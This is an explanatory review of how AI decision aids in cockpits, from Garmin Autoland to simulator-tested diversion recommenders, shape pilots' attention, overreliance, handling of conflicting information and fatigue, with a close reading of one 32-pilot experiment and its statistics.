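# How AI Displays Affect Pilots' Decisions and Cognitive Fatigue

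## What AI shows pilots, and what fatigue means

An AI decision aid in a cockpit interprets flight data and gives pilots a warning, diagnosis, ranking or recommendation. Some aids use models trained on data and others use rules written by engineers, and pilots can find it hard to tell which kind they are using. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) want to know how the form of an aid's output affects what pilots pay attention to, what they decide and how soon they tire.

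On 20 December 2025 one such system took over a flight in Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. When the pressure fell past a set limit, Garmin's emergency descent mode engaged automatically, as did its Autoland system, which can land an aircraft with nobody at the controls. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew towards it and broadcast a synthetic voice message announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Both pilots were conscious, and a pilot flying nearby heard one of them on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through a mask, but the tower controller told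 other traffic that the King Air had no radio. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said afterwards that the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

The crew could have switched Autoland off, but they left it on and monitored it, ready to take over, and it landed the aircraft safely. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator's chief executive attributes their decision to cloud, mountains, icing, an unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin systems. This is the operator's own account, not an investigator's. By that account, the design meant the pilots had to accept the airport, the route, the landing and the mistaken radio message together, or switch Autoland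 off.

### From alerts to AI

Cockpit systems were interpreting information for pilots long before they were called AI. A flight management system computes the route, and a panel shows which mode the autopilot is in. Other systems warn of terrain and nearby traffic. On Airbus aircraft, a central monitoring screen called ECAM lists failures and the actions the crew should take. Pilots combine all this with charts, weather broadcasts, notices about closed runways and a handbook of emergency checklists.

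*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), describes Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts about hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel. The ECAM screen repeatedly listed actions they had already carried out, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually the pilots set the list aside and worked out what was still functioning. ECAM could not assess the whole situation and change its list accordingly.

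On American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007, a light came on because a valve in an engine's starter had stuck open. The pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. When the engine fire alarm followed, it seemed to surprise the first officer, who had not known that a stuck valve could lead to a fire.

AI could have offered the crews of these two flights four kinds of help. A *diagnosis* would have connected the stuck valve with the risk of fire. A *ranking* would have put the most urgent Qantas alerts at the top, and a *prediction* might have shown how far out of balance the aircraft would be by landing. With a *conversational* aid, the crew could have asked which brakes still worked. Whether either crew would have done better with this help is unknown. The line between AI and older automation is blurred because ECAM also interprets data and prescribes actions,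 so the term "AI decision aid" covers rule-based systems too.

### What is flying in late 2026

Garmin Autoland is the clearest example of a certified system. It is used in general aviation, the private and business flying outside the airlines and the military, and was first certified in May 2020. Daleo (2026) reported in October, in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, that more than 2,500 aircraft carry it, and the Colorado landing is its only recorded use in a real emergency. In September, US and European regulators approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, according to *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026). Other general aviation products are in development. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot meant to lead to autonomous flight, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect collision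 hazards.

Comparable work for airliners is still in trials. Airbus (2023) announced tests of automated emergency diversion on an A350-1000 under a project called DragonFly. A diversion is a decision to land somewhere other than the planned destination. Airbus (2026) described its camera-based landing system as "far from commercial certification". Its Optimate project put an A350 cockpit on wheels to test automated taxiing and a virtual assistant that interprets controllers' clearances. Comoglio (2026) reported in October, in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, that Optimate had ended after 500 hours on the tarmac. Conversational assistants are further off. Airbus signed an agreement in May with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (Aviation Week, 2026) lists pilot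 assistance as one of the intended uses.

Dassault Aviation (2026) has flight-tested two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) reports that the algorithms are meant to support the crew and could enter future upgrades.

Some prototypes deal more directly with how pilots decide. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, organises operational information, compares options and flags uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was a finalist in a September competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose general rules for AI are still in draft. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Air-Guardian tracks a pilot's eyes and assists when attention wavers. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* quotes a Forbes writer as saying that it reduced flight risk in tests.

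The most widely installed system has had only one real activation, so service records provide almost no evidence of how pilots in general respond to such aids. Most of the evidence has to come from simulator and laboratory studies, often with mock-ups.

### The designer's choices

One of those mock-ups illustrates the main design choices. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built four versions of a tablet aid for diversions and tested them with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. In one scenario, an engine fails on the way from Geneva to London.

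The simplest version shows *raw data* on a map and in a table of nearby airports, with runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival, and leaves the pilot to interpret it. Another version adds *hints*, which are yellow or red table cells that mark a relevant fact without naming an option. Hints depend on the situation. A crosswind of 16 knots might be unmarked in normal flight but marked once the pilot has entered an engine failure into the system, because the same wind is harder to handle on one engine.

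A *recommendation* names the option to take. Here the aid sorts the table and marks up to three airports. It gives each airport a subscore on every criterion, multiplies the subscores by weights and adds them up. Missing a criterion lowers an airport's score more than exceeding it raises the score, so plenty of spare fuel does not easily make up for a bad crosswind. Zhang and colleagues tuned this formula by hand, without machine learning, and they argue that with so many criteria a pilot would still struggle to work out why one airport ranked first.

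This is why a designer might add an *explanation*, meaning information about why the aid produced its output or how sure it is. In the recommendation version, the coloured cells are explanations because they show which criteria an airport barely meets or fails. The same cells shown without a recommendation are hints. A designer can also display the aid's confidence, such as 80 percent. This number is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that recommendations shown with 80 percent confidence turn out right about eight times in ten, but a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

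AI aids also differ in when they appear. An aid that appears only in an emergency leaves the screen free until then, but the pilot has to start making sense of it at the busiest moment of the flight. An always-on aid can help the pilot understand from the start what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next (situation awareness), so the pilot may already have a fallback airport in mind when the engine fails. However, it also gives the pilot one more thing to look at for hours.

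The last choice is between text and speech. Text stays on the screen, so pilots can reread it. Pilots can hear speech while looking out of the window, but it is gone once spoken, and it competes with the radio.

Experiments seldom vary these choices one at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested one version that gave only hints and was always on, and another that gave only recommendations and appeared only in an emergency. A difference between the two could therefore come from the type of support or its timing. Their remaining version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. Comparing it with the emergency-only version helps separate the two explanations by isolating the effect of the hints in normal flight.

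### Information conflict

An information conflict exists when two sources available to the operator imply different states of the world or different actions. Having too many alerts to read is not in itself a conflict, since the alerts can all be accurate and consistent with each other.

An aid can conflict with an *instrument*. Airbus wants its camera-based system to provide an additional, independent source of position for landing. Independence makes this second source useful, but it also means the two sources can disagree. For example, the cameras might place the runway slightly to the left of where the airport's radio beam places it. At least one of them would be wrong, and the crew may be able to tell which from satellite position or by looking outside.

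It can also conflict with a human. In Colorado the dispute was factual, and the pilots knew the answer, but the controller had little information except the broadcast. Other disputes are about priorities, which instrument readings can't settle. Zhang and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommends Casablanca, the closest airport. Pilots who discussed the case beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, partly because they assumed the medical care would be better and partly because continuing the flight would be easier from there.

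Finally, two aids can conflict. A tablet in the cockpit might rank Hanover first while the airline's planning software ranks Berlin first. Both may be working correctly but weighing fuel and passenger connections differently. Aids that agree can also mislead pilots if they rely on the same outdated weather report.

### Two ways to go wrong with an aid

The Hanover example comes from another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. A power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for traffic. Every other flight bound for Hamburg also has to divert, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover filled up.

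A pilot who diverts to Hanover because the aid recommends it makes a *commission error*, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice. If the aid shows only hints, with no recommendation, no coloured cell marks the traffic. A pilot who therefore never considers the traffic makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. The aid's data has the same gap in both cases, but the form of the display determines which error is more likely.

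Either error counts as *overreliance* if the pilot could have found out that the aid was wrong, for instance by asking air traffic control how busy Hanover was. *Verification* is checking an aid's output against independent information before acting. *Automation bias* is the underlying tendency to rely on the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. On American 1400, the crew did not understand a correct warning light, which is neither kind of error.

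Such errors are hard to count because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, most diversions have no clearly right answer. Experimenters therefore have to build the mistake into the scenario, and a pilot who accepts the "wrong" airport may have had a decent reason.

### Workload and fatigue

*Workload* is the mental demand of a task at a given moment. *Cognitive fatigue* is a gradual decline in the ability or willingness to sustain mental effort. A rested pilot dealing with an engine fire has a very high workload but little fatigue. Six hours into a quiet night flight, a pilot may have very little workload but be very fatigued.

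The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines fatigue as a state of reduced performance resulting from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, or workload (quoted in Binias, Myszor and colleagues, 2020, *Prediction of Pilot's Reaction Time Based on EEG Signals*). This definition suits a rule about who is fit to fly. It is less helpful for interpreting experiments, because the causes call for different remedies and researchers often cite a study of one as evidence about another.

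Fatigue from *lost sleep* comes with early starts, night duties and crossing time zones. It can cause micro-sleeps, brief lapses in which people respond less to their surroundings. A better display might help a sleepy pilot make fewer mistakes, but it cannot replace sleep.

*Long demanding work* can tire even a crew that slept well. The Qantas pilots spent more than 90 minutes reading, judging and acting on alerts, many of them repetitive. In a case like this, reading the display is part of the work, and an aid that removed the repetition might delay fatigue.

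*Long monotonous monitoring* is nearly the opposite condition. Binias and colleagues had 19 people watch the instruments and the outside view during a two-hour simulated flight on autopilot. About every two and a half minutes, a grey box covered most of the main screen, and they pressed a button as fast as they could. All of them reported being well rested, and every session began around noon, so lost sleep probably doesn't explain slow responses. The researchers could predict each person's reaction time from brain activity just before the box appeared, with an average error of 114 milliseconds. This result concerns alertness during monotonous monitoring and does not apply to a crew choosing an airport after a night without sleep, or to one an hour into a cascade of failures.

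An aid that reduces work may therefore ease the load on pilots in an emergency but leave them with even less to do on a long cruise. Airbus argues that smart automation relieves pilots of repetitive tasks and frees them for strategic and safety-critical ones. This claim is about workload, and it could be true even if pilots tire sooner from boredom.

Brain recordings also do not cleanly separate high workload from fatigue. Binias and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the earlier research they review, activity in the theta band, a range of slow waves, rises under high workload and rises again as workload gives way to fatigue. Alpha waves, which are somewhat faster, weaken under high workload and strengthen as fatigue sets in. A rise in theta alone could therefore mean that a pilot is busy or worn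 out.

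## What theory predicts about attention, conflict and fatigue

Because brain recordings can be ambiguous, researchers also observe where pilots look, what they check and which tasks they drop. Five theories make predictions about this behaviour. They came from psychology laboratories, interviews with airline pilots and planning for long space missions, and they do not combine easily into a single account.

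### Where attention goes when an aid is usually right

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency (checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant) both arise from how people divide limited attention. A pilot with several tasks cannot watch everything. If an aid has been right for months, checking its output against the raw data almost never reveals an error, so the pilot spends that time on the radio or the flight path. When nothing goes wrong, the pilot comes to believe that skipping checks is safe and waits even longer before the next one. This continues until the pilot catches the aid in a mistake and starts checking more often again.

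The account predicts that pilots will look at raw data less often as the aid gets more reliable and as other tasks compete for their attention. It also implies that a rare failure will do more damage when the aid has a better record. In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, Sebok, Wickens and Sargent built a similar pattern into S-PRINT, a program that NASA can use to estimate how astronauts would cope when automation fails. The program scores an automated system on how much of the job it does, how reliable it normally is and whether there is an alert when it fails. It adds the scores with equal weight and lengthens the predicted task times according to the total.

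Two reviews of earlier experiments support the first two scores. More automation, and more reliable automation, improved performance while it worked but worsened it on the rare occasions when it failed. By this reasoning, a flaw in a diversion aid that names an airport should do more harm than the same flaw in an aid that only colours table cells, because naming the airport does more of the pilot's job. The penalty for a missing alert applies when a display keeps showing plausible numbers from a broken sensor, but not when the screen goes blank or shows a large X.

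Parasuraman and Manzey also allowed for people who look at the contradicting figure but fail to take it in. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. An eye tracker can show whether a pilot looked at the fuel reading, but not whether the pilot took it in, so an experimenter would also have to ask afterwards what the reading was.

Some withdrawal of attention is sensible in any case. A pilot who rechecked every output would get little benefit from having the aid.

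### Starting from the advice or from the facts

The order in which pilots see information may be as important as how much they look at it. Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, which includes the diversion experiment with 32 pilots, distinguishes backward from forward reasoning. In *backward reasoning*, the pilot starts from the recommended airport and looks for objections to it. In *forward reasoning*, the pilot starts from the weather, fuel and state of the aircraft and works towards an airport.

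Backward reasoning requires pilots to review a formula's recommendation as well as decide where to land. The review is error-prone because the recommendation influences what they check. In the Hamburg scenario, a pilot who reads that Hanover is best will probably check its runway, wind and fuel figures, find them in order and stop, because the display leaves out the traffic. A pilot who started by asking where everyone would go after Hamburg closed might think of the traffic without help from the display.

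Zhang's theory differs from Parasuraman and Manzey's, which suggests that getting pilots to pay more attention to the raw data would help. On Zhang's view, a pilot could read every cell attentively and still go wrong, because the relevant fact is missing and the recommendation has kept the pilot from asking the question that would have brought it to mind.

Pilots who see a wrong recommendation before forming their own view should therefore accept it more often than pilots who have been working through the facts. On a hard decision, a recommendation should also save little time, because reviewing it takes up the time it saved. The results of the diversion experiment match both predictions, though with complications that depend on what the pilots were doing before the emergency.

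Zhang also interviewed pilots, who said that they would not trust an aid blindly but did not want to question it case by case, since that would burden them more than it helped. If they meant this, designers have a problem when an aid's output takes real work to check, because they often assume that a human will catch its errors by judging each recommendation on its merits. Zhang interviewed only four pilots in one study and eight in another, and they gave opinions about aids that they were not flying with.

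### When two sources disagree

Neither theory explains what a pilot does after noticing that two sources contradict each other. Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information*, set out to describe this. They drew on older theories of decision-making under uncertainty and on 62 conflicts that 25 airline pilots faced in a simulated Boeing 737. In each conflict, an uncertified tablet contradicted either the certified navigation display or the air traffic controller. The tablet might show a temporary no-fly area that the controller could not confirm, or show a nearby aircraft in a different position from the one given by the collision-avoidance system.

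The model has three stages:

1. **Detection.** The pilot either notices the conflict or doesn't. A pilot who is using only one source, or who misses the mismatch, acts on the primary source, meaning the certified display or the controller.
2. **Sense making.** The pilot tries to work out why the sources differ and which one is right. This takes information, time and mental capacity. If any of these is short, the pilot typically skips the stage.
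3. **Decide and act.** The pilot tends to act on whichever source shows the more life-threatening situation. Company procedures and the fear of breaking a rule also weigh on the choice. If neither danger nor rules settle it, the pilot goes with the more trusted source.

Nine factors influence these stages. Pilots' comments most often concerned training and procedures (19 of 85 comments), the clarity of the information (18) and knowledge of how a source works (15). Several pilots, for instance, said they could not verify what the controller told them.

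The model makes two testable predictions. The first is that pilots under time pressure will skip the investigation and choose which source to follow based on danger, rules and habit. The second is that pilots will follow a less trusted source when it shows the greater danger, for example by dodging an aircraft that appears only on the tablet.

The evidence for the danger rule is thin. Nine comments mentioned safety, and two of those said the hazard posed little threat. The researchers worked out the order of the steps in informal discussion, and they interviewed the pilots only after all the scenarios, when their memories may have faded. They also used the same conflicts to build the model and to illustrate it, so a proper test needs new pilots and new kinds of conflict.

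In this model, an AI aid could be either the primary or the secondary source. On an uncertified tablet it is the secondary source, so a pilot who misses a conflict will keep following the panel. If regulators certify the aid and airlines train crews to consult it first, it becomes the primary source, and a pilot who misses a conflict will follow the aid without having decided to trust it over other sources.

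### Working out the odds

How much a pilot *should* believe an aid when it conflicts with another source can partly be calculated. Suppose an aid predicts good braking on a wet runway, but the crew of an aircraft that has just landed reports poor braking. The aid is right 90 percent of the time and such reports are right 80 percent of the time, whether the braking is good or poor. Before the prediction and the report, good and poor braking were equally likely.

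Imagine 200 such landings, 100 with good braking and 100 with poor. On the 100 good runways, the aid correctly predicts good braking 90 times, and the crew's report is wrong on a fifth of those, which makes 18 conflicts of this kind. On the 100 poor runways, the aid wrongly predicts good braking 10 times, and the report is right on four fifths of those, which makes 8. So this conflict arises 26 times, and the aid is right in 18 of them. In odds form:

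(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 9 × ¼ = 9 to 4, or about 69 percent for good braking.

The report has pulled the pilot's confidence down from 90 percent to 69, but the aid is still the better bet.

If the display shows 99 percent confidence but the aid is still right only 90 percent of the time, a pilot who takes the number at face value would calculate (0.99 ÷ 0.01) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8), which is about 25 to 1, or 96 percent. The crew's warning then barely lowers the pilot's estimate, even though the runway is as slippery as before.

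Multiplying like this is valid only if the two sources make errors independently. Suppose the second source is the airline's planning software instead of a crew's report, and both it and the aid depend on the same temperature sensor beside the runway. A fault in the sensor can cause the same error in both. In an extreme case, the software is still right 80 percent of the time, but it makes every error the aid makes and some of its own. The aid is then right every time the two disagree, so the figure of 69 percent is far too low.

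Agreement, however, becomes less reassuring. When these two sources agreed, they would be right only about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for two independent sources with the same records. If the crew learns that the sensor has failed today, neither track record applies and the odds return to roughly even.

Whether to check depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A simple rule for verification is to check when

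chance of error × cost of error > cost of the delay.

Suppose that landing on a slippery runway in the belief that it is dry enough carries a loss of 100 units, and that circling while the tower measures the runway again carries a loss of 10. If the aid has a 31 percent chance of being wrong, landing without the check has an expected loss of 31, so the check is well worth it. The inflated confidence figure makes the chance of error appear to be 4 percent and the expected loss 4, which is less than the loss from circling, so a pilot applying the same rule would skip the check and land.

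The rule assumes that the check would reveal the error and that the crew could still act on it. A check that catches only half of the errors is worth half as much, and a second look at a display fed by the same broken sensor is worth nothing. Delay also becomes riskier as fuel burns off, so a check that makes sense an hour before landing may be a bad idea ten minutes before.

The same numbers also support the danger rule that Pittorie and colleagues describe. If no check is possible and diverting carries a loss of 20, the pilot should divert, because 20 is less than 31. The pilot is right to act on the more alarming report even though good braking is more likely than not.

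### Effort, and what a tired person drops

Checking takes effort as well as time. *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, by Earle, Hockey and colleagues, summarises and tests the psychologist Bob Hockey's compensatory control model, in which effort is central. In this model, a person starts a task with an *effort budget*, a limit on how hard they are prepared to work. Within this limit, effort rises and falls with the difficulty of the task. When demands reach the limit, the person can either raise the budget to keep up their standards, which is tiring, or maintain or lower it and accept worse results.

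In this model, fatigue is a signal to stop spending effort on something that may not be worth it, not a sign that mental energy has run out. People can override the signal when the goal matters enough, but they then put less effort into other things. The model therefore predicts that a tired pilot will keep flying the aircraft accurately but will report more effort, answer secondary alarms later and switch to less demanding ways of solving problems. Measuring only flying accuracy would wrongly suggest that fatigue had no effect. Sleep-loss experiments on simulated control tasks have tested this pattern.

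Earle and colleagues asked whether fatigue comes from a task's demands or from the effort people put into meeting them. They trained 28 students to run a simulated spacecraft's air supply and take over by hand when automatic controllers failed. Each student did three 100-minute sessions, with one, three or five controllers failing. To vary motivation, the researchers gave one group standard instructions and told the other that delicate scientific experiments on board depended on keeping the air as close to ideal as possible.

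The extra instructions increased effort without making the task seem more demanding or the students more anxious. But fatigue rose more steeply with the number of failures in the group that had heard them. In a fault-finding puzzle afterwards, that group also made more use of low-effort strategies, such as clicking on nodes more or less at random rather than deducing which parts of a network could be faulty. The puzzle is better evidence than the students' ratings of their own effort and fatigue because it recorded what they did, whereas someone who feels they have tried hard may also expect to feel tired.

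A cockpit display's workload score may therefore not predict how soon pilots tire. Two crews could use identical displays, and the more conscientious crew could finish more tired and check the next problem less carefully. An aid that requires pilots to review every recommendation would mainly tire those who take the reviewing seriously.

### From a quiet cruise to a sudden failure

Hockey's model covers sustained work, but an aid may also fail after hours in which the pilot had almost nothing to do. Researchers working for NASA built a model of that sequence, in which a quiet period is followed by a sudden automation failure and then overload. The model is called CODDMAN, which Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* expands as "Complacency effects on Detection, Diagnosis, and fault MANagement".

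It divides the response to a failure into four stages. During a fuel leak on a night flight over an ocean, *monitoring* would mean comparing the fuel on board with the plan every so often, and *detection* would mean noticing that there is too little. *Diagnosis* would mean working out whether the aircraft has a leak or a bad gauge, and *fault management* would mean closing valves and choosing somewhere to land.

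In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues explain that the model predicts that lost sleep will hurt monitoring more than diagnosis or fault management, even though diagnosis is harder. When members of the group pooled earlier experiments, they found that sleep loss and related fatigue did considerably less harm to complex tasks than to simple ones such as reacting to a light. They attribute this to complex problems being stimulating enough to wake people up. The harm from sleep deprivation was also about three times as large during the biological night.

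A tired crew should therefore be slow to notice the leak but reasonably good at dealing with it once they notice it. A conspicuous alarm should remove much of the delay. Pilots who have just woken from a rest break may be an exception. Sebok and colleagues estimate that grogginess on waking cuts performance by 35 percent, with half of the loss gone after 15 minutes and all of it after 30.

### Does fatigue make people check less, or more?

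The theories disagree about whether tired people check automation less or more. Sebok and colleagues warn that poor sleep and routine work can make people complacent, so that they check less. Similarly, in Pittorie and colleagues' model, a pilot short of mental capacity does not investigate conflicts. Hockey's model also allows for more checking. People who know they are tired may work harder at the main task, and if that task includes checking the aid, they will check it more.

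Clegg and colleagues tested people at 5am and 5pm, without keeping anyone up all night. Forty-nine participants ran a simulated air supply with an aid that diagnosed faults. The 5am group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5pm group. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, the 5am group also took more steps to confirm it than they had for correct ones, while the 5pm group did not. Manzey and colleagues had earlier seen similar extra checking in people who had lost sleep.

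However, the extra checking did not clearly lead to more correct repairs. When the aid was wrong, only 17 percent of repairs were correct on average, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. On a separate test with four simultaneous tasks, people caught 64 percent of the red warning lights at 5am and 85 percent at 5pm. The drop appeared only when one of the other tasks, keeping a moving target centred, was at its hardest.

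Hockey's model is consistent with both results. During training, the researchers had told participants that the aid might fail and that verifying its diagnosis was important, which made checking part of the job. Watching for the red light was part of a task that people in an earlier study had rated boring and low in priority. So what tired pilots keep checking may depend on what they think their main task is. A tired pilot who regards the fuel state as part of flying the aircraft may check it more often than usual, but stop questioning the tablet's ranking of airports within the same hour. To test this, an experimenter could give equally tired crews the same faulty aid, make verification an assigned duty for half of them, and count how often each crew looks at the raw data and how often it catches the mistake.

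## Simulator experiments on choosing where to land

If a recommendation affects what pilots check, pilots who see one should be more likely to miss a fact that isn't on the display. Zhang and colleagues designed one scenario of their diversion experiment to test this. Their results are the fullest evidence on how such aids change pilots' choices. Researchers at NASA, the US Air Force and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested similar aids, mostly by asking pilots how much they trusted or liked them.

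### Four displays, three emergencies

The 32 pilots worked for four German airlines. Only two were captains, and the median pilot had 2,500 flying hours and had diverted once or twice. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their four displays to eight pilots. The *baseline* display showed raw data alone, and only in an emergency. Two others gave *recommendations* or *hints*, and the fourth gave *both*, with hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

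Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 and thought aloud. The researchers told the pilots beforehand that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight.

All the pilots faced the emergencies in the same order. The engine failure out of Geneva came first because the aid's suggestion, Paris Charles de Gaulle, was good and would build some initial trust. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose it. The heart attack over the sea came next. The researchers expected pilots to resist the aid's choice of Casablanca, but 31 accepted it. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the patient needed urgent care. Seven of the eight baseline pilots also picked Casablanca, so the recommendation can't explain the choice.

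By the time Hamburg closed, then, the aid had a good record with nearly everyone who had used it.

### Who thought about the traffic

The aid ranked Hanover first without accounting for traffic. The researchers made Hanover more tempting by giving Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse but workable weather. Pilots who asked what the airline wanted heard that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Pilots who raised the traffic, for example by saying they would ask air traffic control about it, heard that Hanover was running out of room. The researchers counted pilots as overreliant only if they chose Hanover without considering traffic at all.

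| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Only three pilots in the recommendations group set the recommendations aside and came up with their own options. The two who thought of the traffic were among them.

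With groups of eight, luck can produce a large gap. Zhang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to work out how often it would. Across the baseline and recommendations groups, seven of 16 pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic. Suppose the displays made no difference, and these seven would have done the same with either one. There are 11,440 ways to pick seven pilots out of 16. To match or exceed the gap in the experiment, at least six of the seven have to fall in the recommendations group:

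- six there and one in the baseline group: 28 × 8 = 224 ways
- all seven there: 8 ways

The probability is 232 ÷ 11,440, or about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This test is one-sided, so it doesn't count equally large gaps in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they assumed that AI would increase overreliance. Counting both directions doubles the figure to 0.04. A bigger problem is that they ran three such tests, one for each AI display against the baseline, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by three, giving 0.017, which the result narrowly misses. If one fewer pilot in the recommendations group had chosen Hanover, five instead of six, the probability would have been 0.059, above even the uncorrected threshold.

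The size of the effect is even less certain. Six in eight is six times one in eight, so the relative risk is 6. The researchers' 95 percent interval around that number runs from 0.92 to 39, which covers everything from a slight benefit to a disaster. They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.96.

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back gives a factor of about 6.5, so the interval runs from 6 ÷ 6.5 to 6 × 6.5. Nearly all of its width comes from the term 1/1, for the one baseline pilot who chose Hanover. The interval includes 1 (no effect) even though the test gave a p-value of 0.02, because the interval is two-sided and uses an approximation that works poorly in groups this small.

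The relative risk was 4 for hints alone, with a probability of 0.14, and 3 for both together, with a probability of 0.28. Zhang and colleagues compared the AI displays only with the baseline, so these results don't show that hints are safer than recommendations. The same one-sided test between displays gives a probability of 0.30 for recommendations against hints (six pilots against four) and 0.16 for recommendations against both together (six against three).

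The baseline group may also look better than it was. Two of its pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer and did not give traffic as a reason, though a pilot who has already settled on Berlin has little reason to think about Hanover's traffic. Without those two, five pilots in the baseline group thought of the traffic, compared with two in the recommendations group, a gap that chance would produce about 16 percent of the time. Recommendations probably did make some pilots overlook the traffic, but it would take much larger groups to establish how many, and whether hints would have prevented this.

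### Red cells on a safe runway

Half of the hints group chose Hanover, even though they had no recommendation to follow. This was partly because several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking action of "medium to good", and the aid marked those cells red.

In the baseline group, which had no colours, some pilots briefly dismissed the wet runways as not critical and others never mentioned them. Many pilots with an AI display also considered the wet runways not critical but found the red hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and added that this was partly why they looked at Hanover. Three of the eight pilots in the hints group actively looked for airports without highlights.

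Unlike in the case of the missing traffic data, these pilots had an accurate runway report and interpreted it correctly, but the colour led them to give it more weight than it deserved. Checking the report wouldn't remove that influence, because it would only confirm that the runway was slightly wet.

The red cells also complicate the main result. The recommendations display used them as explanations, so its users saw both Hanover in first place and a red mark against Berlin. No group had recommendations without colours. Some of the difference between one pilot in eight and six in eight may therefore come from a badly chosen threshold for braking action, which a designer could fix quickly without changing the recommendations.

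### When the aid saved time

Zhang and colleagues started the clock when a pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, and stopped it when the pilot named an airport. After the engine failure, all three AI displays beat the baseline:

| Display | Average time saved after the engine failure | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | −4 to 174 seconds |
| Hints | 99 seconds | 10 to 188 seconds |
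| Both | 119 seconds | 30 to 208 seconds |

An airliner cruising at 840 kilometres an hour travels about 23 kilometres in 100 seconds. The three AI displays did not differ significantly from each other.

During the heart attack, the baseline pilots decided about as fast as those with recommendations alone or hints alone. Most pilots just checked the nearest airport, which doesn't require AI. The group with both displays was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, although the interval again includes zero (−6 to 170 seconds). Many in the faster group had already settled on Casablanca during the cruise in case something urgent happened, and six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Pilots who first saw Casablanca when it was recommended had to check it before accepting it.

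When Hamburg closed, pilots had no time pressure and decision times did not differ significantly between the groups, so haste is not a good explanation for why so many in the recommendations group missed the traffic. This fits the idea of backward reasoning, in which pilots spend extra minutes reviewing Hanover.

The evidence for this mechanism is less consistent than the evidence for the result, however. After the engine failure, pilots in the hints group more often came up with their own options, while everyone in the recommendations group started from the recommended airports. In the Hamburg scenario, most pilots who had both displays also considered the recommended airports, and the researchers could not tell from what these pilots said whether they reasoned differently from the recommendations group.

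The pilots' preparation also fit the diversion poorly. They spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by the time they considered where to divert, the aircraft had moved and their earlier picture of the situation was out of date. On the way to Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

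### What the pilots valued and feared

When asked what helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named the table itself, which even the baseline display included. Some airlines have crews fill in much the same table by hand from several sources during a diversion, and the pilots valued having it ready more than anything the AI did with it. Fourteen pilots said the colours helped them spot an airport's limitations quickly, but six found so much information overwhelming.

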